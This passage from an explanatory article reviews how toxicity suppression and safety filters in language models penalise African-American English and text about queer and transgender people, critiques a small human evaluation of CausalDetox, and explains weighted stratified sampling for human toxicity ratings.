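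The team also asked crowdworkers to compare each method's continuations with those of plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in African-American English and 50 in White-aligned English. The crowdworkers rated every method's continuations as less toxic than GPT-2's. But the suppressed models' continuations of African-American English prompts were less fluent and matched the prompts' topic and style less closely. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often with these prompts as with White-aligned ones.

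Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Raters unfamiliar with African-American English may mistake it for abuse, and a suppression method can learn this error from the labels, just as classifiers learn to treat group names as signs of toxicity. Part of the general loss of quality probably comes instead from training the methods on news comments and testing them on tweets. This mismatch explains less of the difference between dialects, because both sets of prompts came from Twitter.

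Equal losses do not prove that a method is fair. Welbl and colleagues show that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss on an n-token text by at most −ln(ε) / n per token. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects texts about female actors and lets through only one in 100 million. The model would almost never write about these women, but its loss on a 100-token text about them would rise by at most 18.4 / 100, or 0.18 per token.

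### Newer evidence and possible remedies

Recent studies find similar errors in newer systems, though none of those described below repeats the 2021 experiments on a current model. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 language models rated texts in African-American English as more toxic than texts in standard American English. The average gap was 0.091 points, much smaller than the 0.774-point gap in their ratings of how professional the tone was. Replacing Perspective with a judge model may therefore not remove the dialect error.

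Stranisci and colleagues found a comparable pattern in three guard models. They tested the models on web sentences that at least one of their four filters had flagged. Llama Guard labelled 38.1 percent of the sentences mentioning transgender people unsafe, compared with 21.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68.3 and 43.6 percent. A developer who uses a filter before training and a guard model afterwards can therefore remove text about the same group at both stages. However, the sentences were not matched for content, so differences in content could explain some of the gap.

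General quality filters, as well as toxicity filters, may contribute to a model's difficulty with minority language. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang and tested how well models trained on different mixtures of web text predicted the slang. Models trained on mixtures with Common Crawl text generally did better than those trained on mixtures with FineWeb, a more heavily filtered collection.

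Another study, *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), found a larger dialect difference in an uncensored version of Llama 3.1-8B than in the usual version. The uncensored model's answers to questions in African-American English scored 11 percent higher on a readability scale, which means simpler language, and its accuracy fell by only 1 percent. This counts against the idea that safety training always makes dialect differences worse. But the study measured how simply the model explained its answers rather than how well it could continue text in the dialect, and safety training involves much more than suppressing toxicity.

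One possible remedy is to train the model on harmless examples of the language that filters tend to remove. When Veloso and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model further on their slang examples, its score on a test of anti-queer bias improved for every community tested. They did not test whether this training repairs a model after toxicity suppression, or whether toxic output stays low.

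Xu and colleagues suggest correcting the labels before using them for suppression. This addresses the cause more directly but costs more. They also note that existing methods for removing bias from data were far from perfect. Developers could also test each suppression method on matched, harmless texts about different groups and reduce its strength if the losses diverge, though this would leave more toxic text.

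### A recent human evaluation

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) shift the activations of attention heads that they estimate to cause toxic text. An earlier method, ITI, chooses the heads whose activations best predict toxicity. Wang, Chen and colleagues asked people to rate outputs one at a time, which gives an estimate of how much toxicity fell. The pairwise comparison for DExperts could not provide that estimate.

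Two raters, who did not know which method had produced each output, judged Llama-3-8B's outputs for 60 prompts, 20 from each of three datasets. The last column gives the average Detoxify score from the team's automatic tests on the same datasets.

| Method | Human toxicity rating | Average Detoxify score |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 0.240 | 0.341 |
| ITI | 0.203 (−15%) | 0.274 (−20%) |
| CausalDetox | 0.184 (−23%) | 0.254 (−26%) |

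Human and automatic measures show similar reductions in toxicity, and both rank CausalDetox first. Plenty of toxic text remains after suppression, so false positives distort this kind of comparison much less than they did for Welbl and colleagues' strongest methods.

The human test is too small to confirm the ranking. The new method beats ITI by about one output in 60 and the unmodified model by about three. Both raters were among the paper's authors. They agreed on 87 percent of toxicity labels, but because most labels were "non-toxic", they would have agreed on about 67 percent by chance. That implies a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.6.

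The three averages also do not quite fit the described design. Each of the 60 outputs received two yes-or-no ratings, so every average should be a multiple of 1/120, but none is. Missing ratings could explain this, and readers could check if every rating were published.

### Drawing a sample for human raters

A purely random sample wastes most of the raters' time when toxicity is rare. If 0.5 percent of outputs are toxic, 500 random outputs will contain two or three toxic ones. Evaluators can instead sort the outputs by classifier score, rate more of the high-scoring ones, and weight the results to match the full set:

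estimated toxic outputs in a band = outputs in the band × share of its rated outputs that people call toxic

In this invented example, people rate 500 outputs from each of two sets of 10,000.

| Score band | Rated per set | Outputs without suppression | Rated toxic | Estimated toxic | Outputs with suppression | Rated toxic | Estimated toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 100 | 500 | 80 | 400 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
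| 0.5 to 0.75 | 100 | 500 | 50 | 250 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 700 | 2 | 14 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 200 | 8,000 | 3 | 120 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 10,000 | 153 | 970 | 10,000 | 37 | 59 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 1,000 outputs without suppression and 300 with it, a cut of 70 percent. The weighted share of outputs that humans rated toxic falls from 9.7 to 0.6 percent, a cut of 94 percent. Without the weights, the figures would be 30.6 and 7.4 percent, because the sample deliberately over-represents toxic outputs.

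Finding no toxic text among 200 outputs in the lowest-scoring band is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent, or 135 of the band's 9,000 outputs. The total number of toxic outputs could then be 194 instead of 59, and the reduction in toxic outputs about 80 percent. Rating more outputs in this band would reduce the uncertainty far more than rating more high-scoring ones.

Dobi and colleagues use a continuous version of this approach, in which an item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. For the same number of labels, this method yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, making the chance proportional to the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46 percent. Using the fourth power of the score made the margin 2.9 times as wide as it was with the score itself, because a few low-scoring items then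 carried very large weights.

An inaccurate classifier makes estimates from this kind of sample less precise but does not bias them, because its scores are used only to choose which texts people read. In the same simulation, a much worse classifier widened the margin of error by 63 percent but barely changed the average estimate. The method therefore avoids the main weakness of the correction formula, as long as every output has some chance of being selected and the weights are correct.

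Comparing dialects or identity groups requires a separate sample for each. Reliably detecting a difference between toxicity rates of 10 and 15 percent takes about 680 randomly chosen outputs per group, more than the 100 that Welbl and colleagues used.

Oversampling also exposes raters to more abuse. Welbl and colleagues allowed at most 30 percent of the sample to score above 0.5, let raters opt out, and gave them access to support. Even so, 62 percent of the raters reported at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.
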